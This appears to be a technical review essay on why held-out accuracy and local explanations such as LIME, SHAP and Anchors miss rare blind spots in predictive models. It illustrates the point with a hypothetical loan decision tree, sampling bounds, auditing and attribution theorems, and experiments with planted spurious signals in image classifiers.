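# Blind Spots and Outlier Behaviour of Interpretable Models: What Test Accuracy and Explanations of Single Predictions Miss

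## What accuracy tests and explanations of single predictions examine

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose full workings a person can read, such as a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules. Hospitals, courts and lenders use predictive models to estimate who will fall ill, be arrested again or repay a loan. Many of these models are black boxes, because the formula is too complicated to follow or its owner keeps it secret. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model, interpretable or not, usually has its accuracy on past cases held back from training and explanations of individual predictions. Both cover only the inputs someone has tried, so a model can do well on both and still produce absurd outputs for other inputs.

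### Held-out accuracy and confidence

A developer starts with past cases whose outcomes are known, such as old loans with a record of whether the borrower repaid. Most of these serve as training data, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit them. The developer keeps the rest back to test the finished model, and the share it predicts correctly is its held-out accuracy. This test shows when a model has merely memorised its training data, but it misses any defect present in both sets of cases, since both come from the same source.

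Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Atheism" and "Christianity" with 94% held-out accuracy, partly by using words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would score 50%. A second classifier, trained with many of these words removed, scored higher on the web pages (69.0%) but lower on the held-out posts (88.6%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

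Accuracy is also an average, so rare inputs hardly affect it. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) distinguish risk, where the probabilities of harm are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where they are not. Standard training minimises average error and so deals only with risk. They note that in regions with no training data, the model's output depends entirely on the kind of function the developer chose to fit.

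Most classifiers also produce a confidence between 0 and 1 with each prediction. In a decision tree, it is typically the share of training cases at that point in the tree that had the predicted outcome. Developers often pass low-confidence cases to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept this practice where training cases are plentiful. Where there are few or none, they consider the confidence fairly meaningless and would send every case with a rare combination of features to a person, whatever its confidence.

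### Models that a person can read

Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability, as Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) complain in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat it as a set of constraints that differ from field to field, and they distinguish models whose full calculations a person can understand from models that a person can understand only in part. The stricter sense, understanding the full calculations, is the one that matters for hidden flaws, because these may well be in the part of a model that nobody can understand.

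A decision tree sends each case through a branching series of conditions to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first one that applies gives the prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a rule list that an algorithm found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on that data were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

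A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weights are small whole numbers, the model is a scoring system that people can calculate by hand. In one of Rudin's examples, a released prisoner gets one point for being aged 18 to 24, loses one for being 40 or over, and gets as many as three for prior arrests. A total of −1 corresponds to an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 corresponds to a 95.3% risk.

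A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces the fixed weights with curves:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to x_d are the features, and each f is a curve for one feature, which may rise, flatten or fall again. Where the task calls for a probability, a fixed function converts the score into one. Plotting every curve shows the whole model. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released one kind of GAM, the explainable boosting machine, as free software. It builds its curves from many small decision trees, cycling through the features one at a time in steps so small that the order of the features does not matter. It can also add terms for pairs of features. In their tests on five datasets, it matched or came close to the best opaque method.

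Even a model in readable form can be hard to interpret. Rudin remarks that older tree-growing algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate, and few people will read 200. Measuring the uncertainty of an explainable boosting machine's curves has required heavy computation, a problem that Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) set out to fix in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*. Without that measurement, a section of a curve based on five cases can look as reliable as one based on five thousand.

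### Explaining one prediction

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over its whole range of inputs. A readable model serves as its own global explanation. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For a black box, a developer can train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it, and read that instead. A local explanation accounts for one prediction and holds at most for inputs near the one that produced it. Four methods of producing local explanations are well known.

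Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME along with their newsgroup example. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting words from a text at random. It runs the model on each copy, gives most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a short linear model to the results. For a text, the user sees a few words with their weights in the linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a linear model that is faithful to the original model near one input may not be faithful to it everywhere.

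SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, divides one prediction among the features. It starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the case's feature values one by one, recording how much each changes the expected output. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages these changes over all orders. The resulting shares add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For most other models, exact calculation is hard, so software approximates the shares.

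The saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) show how strongly a small change in each pixel of an image would affect the score for a class, with the strongest effects appearing as bright spots. The maps locate the influential pixels but don't show how the network uses them. Rudin shows one image for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

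*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of weights. The rule is a set of conditions that, when met, almost always leads to the same prediction whatever the other features are. In the paper's experiments, "almost always" means in at least 95% of the altered cases. The search adds one condition at a time until the rule reaches that level. For a lending model made of 400 boosted trees, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which was enough for a prediction of "bad loan". Anchors have the advantage of a clear boundary, since each applies only where its conditions hold. The paper adds that its examples cover only part of the input space.

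All four methods need an input that somebody has already picked. The LIME paper includes a procedure for picking a small, varied set of cases to show a user, giving priority to features that appear in many explanations. This is a sensible way to find a widespread fault, such as reliance on the word "Posting", but a poor way to find a rare one.

### A loan tree with one rare leaf

Suppose a bank fits a decision tree with four conditions and five leaves to 100,000 past loans, and approves an application whenever the tree predicts repayment.

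| Leaf | Conditions | Decision | Past loans | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Credit score below 600, with a guarantor | Approve | 4,000 | 85% |
| B | Credit score below 600, no guarantor | Refuse | 21,000 | 38% |
| C | Score 600 or more, repayments at most 40% of income | Approve | 60,000 | 93% |
| D | Score 600 or more, repayments above 40% of income, fewer than 30 open credit accounts | Refuse | 14,995 | 42% |
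| E | Score 600 or more, repayments above 40% of income, 30 or more open credit accounts | Approve | 5 | 100% |

Leaf E covers 1 applicant in 20,000. The tree refuses people whose repayments would take up too much of their income, unless they already have thirty credit accounts, in which case it approves them with 100% confidence. That leaf is based on five borrowers, who all happened to repay. Any loan officer who reads the table can see within a minute that this is odd.

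The usual checks do much worse. If new applicants resemble the old ones, held-out accuracy will be about 81%. A test on 2,000 held-out loans would most likely include no borrowers from leaf E. If it included one who had defaulted, measured accuracy would drop by 0.05 percentage points.

Explanations of decisions about ordinary applicants don't help either. A typical approved applicant belongs to leaf C, which depends only on the score and the repayments. A full printout of the path to leaf D would include "fewer than 30 open credit accounts", but Anchors does not need that condition. Of every 15,000 applicants with a score of 600 or more and repayments above 40% of income, the tree refuses 14,995, or 99.97%, so a rule with just those two conditions is far above the 95% that Anchors requires. LIME and SHAP would give the number of accounts a weight near zero, as long as applicants with thirty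 or more accounts are also rare among the comparison cases. An explanation of a leaf E applicant's decision would reveal the odd condition, but somebody would first have to think of asking for one.

### Weaknesses, unknown unknowns, blind spots and outliers

The same tree illustrates four terms that are easy to confuse. The bank refuses the people in leaf D, 42% of whom would have repaid. The tree is often wrong there, but this weakness is known because the tree's confidence is only 58%. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls such low-confidence errors known unknowns.

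An unknown unknown is an input that a model gets wrong with high confidence, in a way its makers did not anticipate. One example is a leaf E applicant who defaults. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures in which every dog was black and every cat was white or brown. It can separate the two by colour alone, and it then confidently labels a white dog a cat. Such errors tend to cluster. A blind spot is a describable group of inputs where they cluster without the users' knowledge, such as white dogs, or leaf E if its applicants generally default. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) require that one human concept unite the group and that the classifier do significantly worse on it. Newer work such as *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses the term "error slices" for much the same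 thing.

Outlier behaviour is an extreme or unexpected output on a rare or unusual input, whether or not the output is correct. Leaf E counts even if people with thirty accounts turn out to be very reliable borrowers. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a model may depart widely from a trusted one because it has picked up a useful pattern, so a large departure is a reason to investigate but does not prove danger.

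### Why readable models might be safer

Two claims connect readability with safety. The first is that readable models are safer because people can inspect them. Rudin supports this claim by criticising the alternative, which is to explain a black box with a second model. The second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even when the two models give the same outputs, they may do so for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race was among the terms that mattered, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS quite possibly does not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.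 A readable model supplies its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from the model.

Varshney and Alemzadeh reach a similar position from safety engineering, where "inherently safe design" means removing a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by not using hydrogen in an airship. People who examine a readable model can find features or curves that only capture quirks of the data and remove them before they cause harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count explaining and repairing a black box as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

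Varshney and Alemzadeh allow that readable models may lose some accuracy by standard measures, but Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, at least for data with meaningful features. She cites her work on electrical failures in New York, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data brought much larger gains.

Neither dispute addresses the weakest step, the assumption that people who can inspect a model will notice what is wrong with it. Rudin and colleagues note that a readable model lets users decide whether to trust it, but that users may decide badly. The assumption is easy to accept for a tree with five leaves and harder to accept for larger models. Checking one's understanding against familiar cases can't replace inspecting the model because, as Barbiero and colleagues point out, success on the training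 samples doesn't guarantee success on unseen ones. Even 100 on-or-off pixels allow about 10³⁰ different inputs, far too many to check.

This leads to the other claim, that inspection needs to be directed to unusual inputs. Wei and colleagues, a group that includes Varshney, call the earlier arguments qualitative. They argue that a key way models can cause harm is by producing grossly unexpected outputs on inputs that are poorly represented in the training data. They propose finding such inputs by computing the maximum deviation, the largest gap between a model and a trusted reference. On this view, reading the model is not enough by itself, and readability matters mainly because it makes the search easier.

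The evidence on these claims comes from proofs, experiments, case reports and computations. A mathematical proof establishes what must happen whenever its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold. In experiments, researchers plant a flaw, or show a model's workings to only some people, and count the results, which may not carry over to other models or to professionals at work. Case reports come from people who found a flaw in a model built for real use. They show that people can find flaws by reading a model, but they give no success rate, because nobody can report the flaws that readers overlooked. A computation can sometimes find a given model's most extreme output exactly, over a stated set of inputs, but someone who knows the field must then judge whether that output would do any harm.

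## Mathematical limits of test samples and local explanations

Testing on a sample of cases can rule out common faults but not rare ones, and elementary probability shows roughly how common a fault must be for the test to rule it out. Explanations of single predictions also have limits, but these are harder to state because each theorem requires a definition of what an explanation is and what someone hopes to learn from it.

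### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of the cases it will meet, and a tester tries it on n independent cases from the same source. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains is the 95% upper bound:

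(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation reduces to np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a side effect has not appeared in any patient, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact formula for small trials. The result is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so it can make a side effect look more common than it is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

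A model that is right 81% of the time, like the loan tree, will almost never get through a sizeable test without an error. The rule still applies to any kind of failure that the tester can recognise and count, such as approving somebody who already owes more than they earn, but the tester has to think of it beforehand.

The same arithmetic gives the sample size needed to include even one member of a rare group. Leaf E of the loan tree, which approves heavily indebted people if they have thirty or more credit accounts, covers 1 applicant in 20,000.

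| Cases | Upper bound on failure rate if none fail | Leaf E applicants expected | Chance of meeting none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 50 | Practically zero |

Even a test of 10,000 cases, which is large by most standards, would more often than not include none that reach leaf E. If the bank then used the tree on a million applicants, about 50 would reach it.

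Seeing a few such applicants is not enough to tell whether the leaf's prediction is reliable. All five past borrowers in leaf E repaid, but with n = 5 the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the default rate. (The shortcut 3/n gives 60%, but it is only accurate for larger samples.) Even 45% is too low, because the formula is valid only if the group was chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes, and the learning algorithm created leaf E because those five people had repaid.

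### Rare groups inside a good average

Suppose a different model is tested on 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, including all 20 from a group that it always gets wrong. Its accuracy is 99%, and repairing the fault would raise it to 99.2%. The margin of error on the 99% figure is about 0.2 percentage points either way, so a developer who tested the faulty and repaired models on separate samples of this size could easily attribute the difference to chance.

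A table of results by group would expose the fault at once, because it would show 20 errors in 20 cases. Drug companies already apply the rule of three to age groups and to each sex separately. For a group of 20 cases with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 14%, which is weak but better than no bound. Choosing the groups is difficult because 20 yes-or-no features define 9,120 different groups by three conditions each, and some of them will look bad by luck alone.

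None of these bounds hold when the model is used on cases from a different source than the test sample. Suppose the bank starts advertising to people who collect credit cards for the rewards, and the share of applicants in leaf E rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. A million applicants now include 5,000 from leaf E instead of 50, though the tree and its test report are unchanged. The newsgroup classifier's measured drop in accuracy on web pages is an example of the same problem, and models with equal held-out accuracy can behave very differently on such inputs. The bounds also weaken when test cases are not independent. Ten thousand loans made by one branch in one good year are weaker evidence than ten thousand spread over a decade.

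### Checking explanations from outside

Local explanations might seem to make up for some of this, because many of them cover more than the case they explain. An Anchors rule, for example, applies to every case that meets its conditions. A few thousand such rules, if reliable, could describe a model's behaviour over much of its input range, including regions with few test cases.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how anyone could tell whether local explanations are reliable. They consider a company that screens job applicants with a secret model and also controls the software that explains its decisions, which gives it a motive to make the explanations look fair. A regulator or a group of applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for contradictions.

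In their definition, the model f answers yes or no, and a local explanation at an input x has two parts. One is a region R around x, and the other is a simple rule g that should agree with f inside that region. For Anchors, R is a box and g gives the same answer everywhere in it. Methods based on gradients, such as saliency maps, amount to a small ball around x with a linear rule inside, and LIME is similar. If x′ is a new case from the same source as the data, two quantities describe the explanation:

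local loss = probability that g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ falls in R

local mass = probability that x′ falls in R

In the loan tree, the short anchor for a leaf D refusal is "score of 600 or more and repayments above 40% of income". Its local mass is 15%, because 15,000 of the 100,000 past borrowers meet both conditions. Its local loss is 5 in 15,000, or 0.03%, because the tree approves the five of them who fall in leaf E.

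The auditor receives n random cases with the model's decisions and explanations, but cannot choose the cases or look inside the model. From these, the auditor must estimate the share of bad explanations, meaning those whose local loss is at least some threshold γ, such as 10%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count bad explanations instead of averaging the losses because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

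The auditor can split the cases in two. For each explanation in one half, the auditor finds the cases from the other half that fall in its region and counts how many contradict the rule. This works well when the regions are large. With 10,000 cases to check against, a region with a local mass of 1% will contain about 100 of them. A region that covers only leaf E has a local mass of 1 in 20,000, so the auditor would need about two million cases to find 100.

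The main theorem shows that no cleverer procedure gets round this in general. Let λ be the smallest local mass of any explanation and ε the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances. There are constants c₀ and c₁ such that an auditor with no more than

n = c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases can be wrong with probability at least one third. When ε is small, the data needed grows roughly as 1/λ. The splitting procedure needs an amount that also grows as 1/λ, apart from factors that depend on the tolerances, so the two results nearly meet.

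The proof must cover an auditor who combines weak evidence from many regions, each containing only a case or two. It divides the inputs into boxes and gives every box the same explanation, "always yes". In each box, the model answers no on some share of inputs, and that share is drawn at random from one of two lists. The lists have the same average, the same average square, and so on up to a high power. With only a few cases in a box, the probability of any pattern of answers depends only on those averages, so it is the same for both lists and the auditor cannot tell which one is in use. But the lists differ in how many shares exceed γ, and therefore in the correct result of the audit.

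The theorem assumes that error tolerances are below 1/48, that γ is below 1/3, and that λ is smaller than the square of one of the tolerances. It also requires the data to vary continuously in at least one feature around every point, which excludes tables where every feature has only a few possible values. The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that for every auditor there is some model and some set of explanations on which the auditor fails, but it does not show that ordinary models are this hard to audit.

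Even a successful audit is of limited use for finding rare faults. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard it as necessary for trust but not sufficient. In the loan tree, the short anchor for leaf D would pass with a local loss of 0.03%, although it omits the condition about thirty accounts that a loan officer would want to question. Local loss, like held-out accuracy, weights cases by how common they are, so rare faults barely affect it.

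### Three spheres

The theorem's practical importance depends on how small the regions are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d features in which they have to be tiny. Each data point is equally likely to lie on any of three concentric spheres. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the others are very slightly smaller and larger. The model outputs no on the middle sphere and yes on the other two. An explanation consists of a ball and a linear rule, which divides the ball with a flat cut into a yes side and a no side.

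When the explained point lies on the outer sphere, a large ball contains wide, curved pieces of neighbouring spheres that no flat cut can separate. In a small enough ball, the pieces are almost flat and a cut can separate them, but in many dimensions such a ball contains almost none of the data. The theorem, which assumes at least five features, shows that the explanation has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d). For d = 20, that mass is about 9 in 10 billion. An auditor would have to collect more than a billion cases, on average, to find one other case in the region.

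The example is artificial. With 20 features, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than a millionth of the radius, and few real datasets have yes and no cases packed so closely in such a regular pattern. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images are also extremely local, because a saliency map fits the image it came from and would be useless for almost any other. They accept that Anchors can give checkable explanations for tabular data with few features, which would include the loan tree's data.

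The obstacle also applies only to auditors without access to the model. Anyone allowed to read the three-sphere model could describe it completely in one sentence: it outputs no at distance 1 from the centre and yes just inside or outside. An auditor who could choose the inputs would not have to wait for a billion random cases either. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking explanations of complex models will require a third party with more access, but they leave open how much.

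None of these results apply to SHAP, because it does not specify a region in which its shares hold or a simple rule to compare with the model, so local loss and local mass are undefined. This does not make SHAP any easier to check, and other theorems apply to it.

### What a feature's share leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if each feature's share for the sum of two models equals the sum of its shares for the separate models. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

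In a GAM, two models can give an applicant the same SHAP share for a feature even though their curves slope in opposite directions at the applicant's value. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature's SHAP share in a GAM is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 80,000, and consider two possible curves for income. One rises steadily from −0.5 to 1.5. The other rises steadily from 0 to 1 at an income of 40,000, then falls steadily back to 0 at 80,000. Both curves have an average height of 0.5 and a height of 0.75 at an income of 50,000, so an applicant who earns 50,000 gets a share of +0.25 for income from either model. Earning 8,000 more would raise the applicant's score by 0.2 under the first curve and lower it by 0.2 under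 the second.

An applicant who read +0.25 as a sign that a higher income would help might be right or wrong, and couldn't tell which from the number. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is quite general. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, a complete and linear method can't answer questions about how the model behaves near a given input any better than random guessing. The class has to allow a model to bend near the input and compensate elsewhere, as the falling curve does, and neural networks can easily do this.

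Linear models avoid this problem because each feature's weight has the same sign everywhere. A gradient also gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes to the input, though these may be too small to matter. It is more useful to alter the input many times and record the model's outputs. The model's owner can easily do this, but a rejected applicant may not be able to. A GAM doesn't need this testing, because its plotted curves already show how changing each feature affects the output.

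Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models rely on different correlated features, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a lender records both annual income and monthly salary, which carry nearly the same information. One good model may rely on income and another, equally good, on salary. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and salary first for the other. A stable ranking must stay the same if the lender retrains and gets the other model. A complete ranking must put one of the two features ahead. The proof requires only that such models exist. Its core takes four lines and has been checked by computer, along with some 300 other theorems in the paper.

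One option is to average SHAP shares over many retrained models, but the average does not describe any particular model. Reading a simple model shows for certain which of the two features it uses, though retraining may still produce a model that uses the other.

### When a local explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues look for the conditions under which explanations are informative. To define this, they represent what the recipient already knows as a class F of models that might be in use. The prediction at x₀ rules out the models in F that would have predicted something else there, leaving a smaller class, F_predict. The explanation then rules out the models that would have had a different explanation, leaving F_explain.

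Ruling out some models is not enough, because they might differ from the others only in ways that never matter. So Günther and colleagues take a random sample S of other inputs and consider all the combinations of outputs that the remaining models could produce on it. An explanation is informative if it removes at least one such combination with more than zero probability:

Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

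This requirement is very weak. An explanation that determines the model's behaviour only in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ will meet it, provided that some data could fall there.

SHAP fails even this test when the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. In the widely used version that Günther and colleagues analyse, the shares depend on the model's average output and its outputs at points that match x₀ exactly in at least one feature. If the features are continuous, a random sample will almost surely contain no such points. A deep enough tree can therefore give each sampled point its own tiny leaf, with any output, without changing the shares at x₀. The same holds for GAMs whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. Each share has a clear meaning in a GAM, but the recipient learns the height of each curve at only one value.

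SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree has depth at most K. Such a tree has at most 2^K leaves, so it cannot fit a large sample freely and also match the given shares. Similarly, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but they become informative when there is a known limit on how fast the gradient can change.

Anchors are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth whenever their precision, the share of cases in the box with the same decision, is strictly between 0 and 100%. Even if a rule holds for 95% of the cases in the box, the other 5% could be anywhere in it, including at every point of a given finite sample. A perfect anchor, with 100% precision, is informative for trees of any depth.

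In the loan tree, a perfect anchor for leaf D, unlike the short anchor, would have to include "fewer than 30 open credit accounts", or some narrower condition that excludes leaf E. That condition would give a careful reader a reason to look further. However, sampling cannot prove that an anchor is perfect. Within the short anchor's box, 1 case in 3,000 belongs to leaf E, so by the rule of three it takes about 9,000 random cases from the box to have a 95% chance of finding an exception. Anyone who has the tree itself can check an anchor without sampling by reading the conditions on each path.

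Counterfactual explanations likewise vary in how informative they are. They show a person an altered version of their case that would have received the other decision. If the altered case is the closest one possible, every closer case must get the original decision, which makes the explanation informative. The search methods used in practice don't guarantee that they find the closest case, and an arbitrary counterfactual only gives the decision at one more point.

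By this standard, collecting many explanations does not help. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided, in the case of anchors, that the boxes do not overlap. This conclusion depends heavily on their strict definition, which counts only the behaviour that a recipient can exclude with certainty. A thousand consistent explanations might still make a bizarre model improbable without excluding it, but Günther and colleagues leave arguments of that kind to future work. Their results cover only tabular data, and most of the theorems assume that the data have a positive density. A feature like "has a guarantor" violates this assumption because many people share exactly the same value.

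This problem does not arise for someone with full access to the model. For them, F contains only that model, so a local explanation cannot rule out any others. The explanation may still help them understand the model, even though it adds no new information.

### How long a complete explanation must be

Explanations that cover all of a model's behaviour, rather than single predictions, also have mathematical limits. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold together: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret it. They leave interpretability undefined and require only that the explanation be short, since nobody can read and remember an unlimited amount of text.

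The proof treats an explanation as a means of compressing data. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to output y for input x. Suppose an explanation e is completely faithful, so that a fixed program can use it to calculate these probabilities as precisely as anyone wants. A standard coding method can then record the correct output in about −log Q(y | x) bits, which is a small number if the model considered that output likely. The explanation and this code together form a recipe for producing y from x. No recipe can be shorter than the shortest program that does the job, whose length is the Kolmogorov complexity C(y | x). Hence

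−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the maximum number of bits per character, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model or the case. If a typical correct output takes 10,000 bits to specify and a good model reduces this to 2,000, the explanation has to supply about 8,000 bits, or more than 1,100 characters of plain English text. This holds for an explanation of the model's behaviour on a single input, and an explanation of the whole model cannot be shorter, apart from a constant.

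The limit does not apply to simple tasks, because C(y | x) is small for them. It also does not apply to partial explanations, which are not completely faithful. Replacing the model with a simple surrogate avoids the limit too, but worsens performance. Suzuki and Wang conclude that rules for governing AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

That conclusion is reasonable for systems that write text or generate images, but it does not carry over to models that make yes-or-no decisions. The shortest program that prints "yes" or "no" takes only a few bits, whatever the input, so C(y | x) never exceeds a small constant and the inequality places no useful limit on the explanation. A complicated yes-or-no model may well need a long description, but this theorem does not prove that it does. Five lines are enough to describe the loan tree's decision for every applicant, including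 those in leaf E.

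## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

Theorems can show that some explanations leave a flaw hidden, but not how often people miss flaws in practice. To measure that, researchers plant known flaws in models. They alter the training data until a model relies on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in that data but has no real connection with the task. Then they test whether explanations of single predictions would reveal the flaw to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Most of these experiments use image-classifying neural networks, which nobody can read directly.

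### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

To find out whether explanations would help, the researchers trained networks for three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For hand X-rays, they pasted the tag onto the images of children in the pre-puberty stage. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

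Altered training images do not guarantee that a network uses the signal, so Adebayo and colleagues checked each network. They took images without the signal that the network had assigned to some other class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the marked class:

spurious score = share of these images that the network assigns to the marked class once they contain the signal

A network counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The score comes from changing inputs and observing outputs, so it does not depend on any explanation. The engineer could not use it, though, because computing it requires knowing which signal to add.

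They then compared explanations from flawed and sound networks in three ways. Known-signal detection measures how closely a flawed network's explanation of an image containing the signal matches an ideal explanation, which would give all the importance to the signal. A high value is good.

The cause-for-concern score measures how similar the flawed network's explanations are to a sound network's on images without the signal. An unsuspecting person might look only at such images. A high score is bad because the flawed network's explanations would not arouse suspicion.

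False alarm again measures how similar the two networks' explanations are, on images with the signal. If they are very similar, a sound network will appear to rely on the signal too. A variant compares the sound network's explanations with the ideal explanation for a flawed network.

### Heatmaps of important pixels

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by its importance, and for images these scores form a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues tested four such methods. The gradient method produces the saliency map described earlier, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and keeps only positive contributions.

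They measured the similarity of heatmaps with a standard index of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the scores for hand X-rays:

| Signal | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
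| Tag | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag | False alarm (against the ideal) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur | Known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur | Cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur | False alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When an image contained the tag, the flawed networks' heatmaps highlighted it fairly well. Known-signal detection ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 for knees and from 0.71 to 0.88 for dogs. Someone who already suspects the tag can therefore see it highlighted in the heatmap of a tagged image. For the blur, known-signal detection was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all three tasks, so even a person who suspected it would have had trouble confirming it from a heatmap.

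The result for visible signals agrees with *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by Adebayo, Muelly and others. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images could sort pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy. By the more lenient of two comparisons, heatmaps from all 15 methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, matched the background with scores of 0.78 to 0.98. In that study too, the researchers knew in advance which signal to look for.

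The heatmaps were worse at identifying sound networks. For dog breeds, gradient maps from sound networks matched the ideal tag-only map slightly better (0.76) than those from flawed networks (0.71). With the other three methods, flawed networks scored only 0.02 to 0.07 higher, so a highlighted tag in a dog picture is almost no evidence that the network uses the tag. For hand X-rays, the gap was wider (0.09 to 0.21), and the heatmaps gave some evidence of whether the network used the tag.

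### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not produce heatmaps. One, concept activation, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that a person has chosen. The method they used, TCAV, takes example images of the concept and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. It then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score for the class. For hand X-rays, the concepts were the planted signals and six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints.

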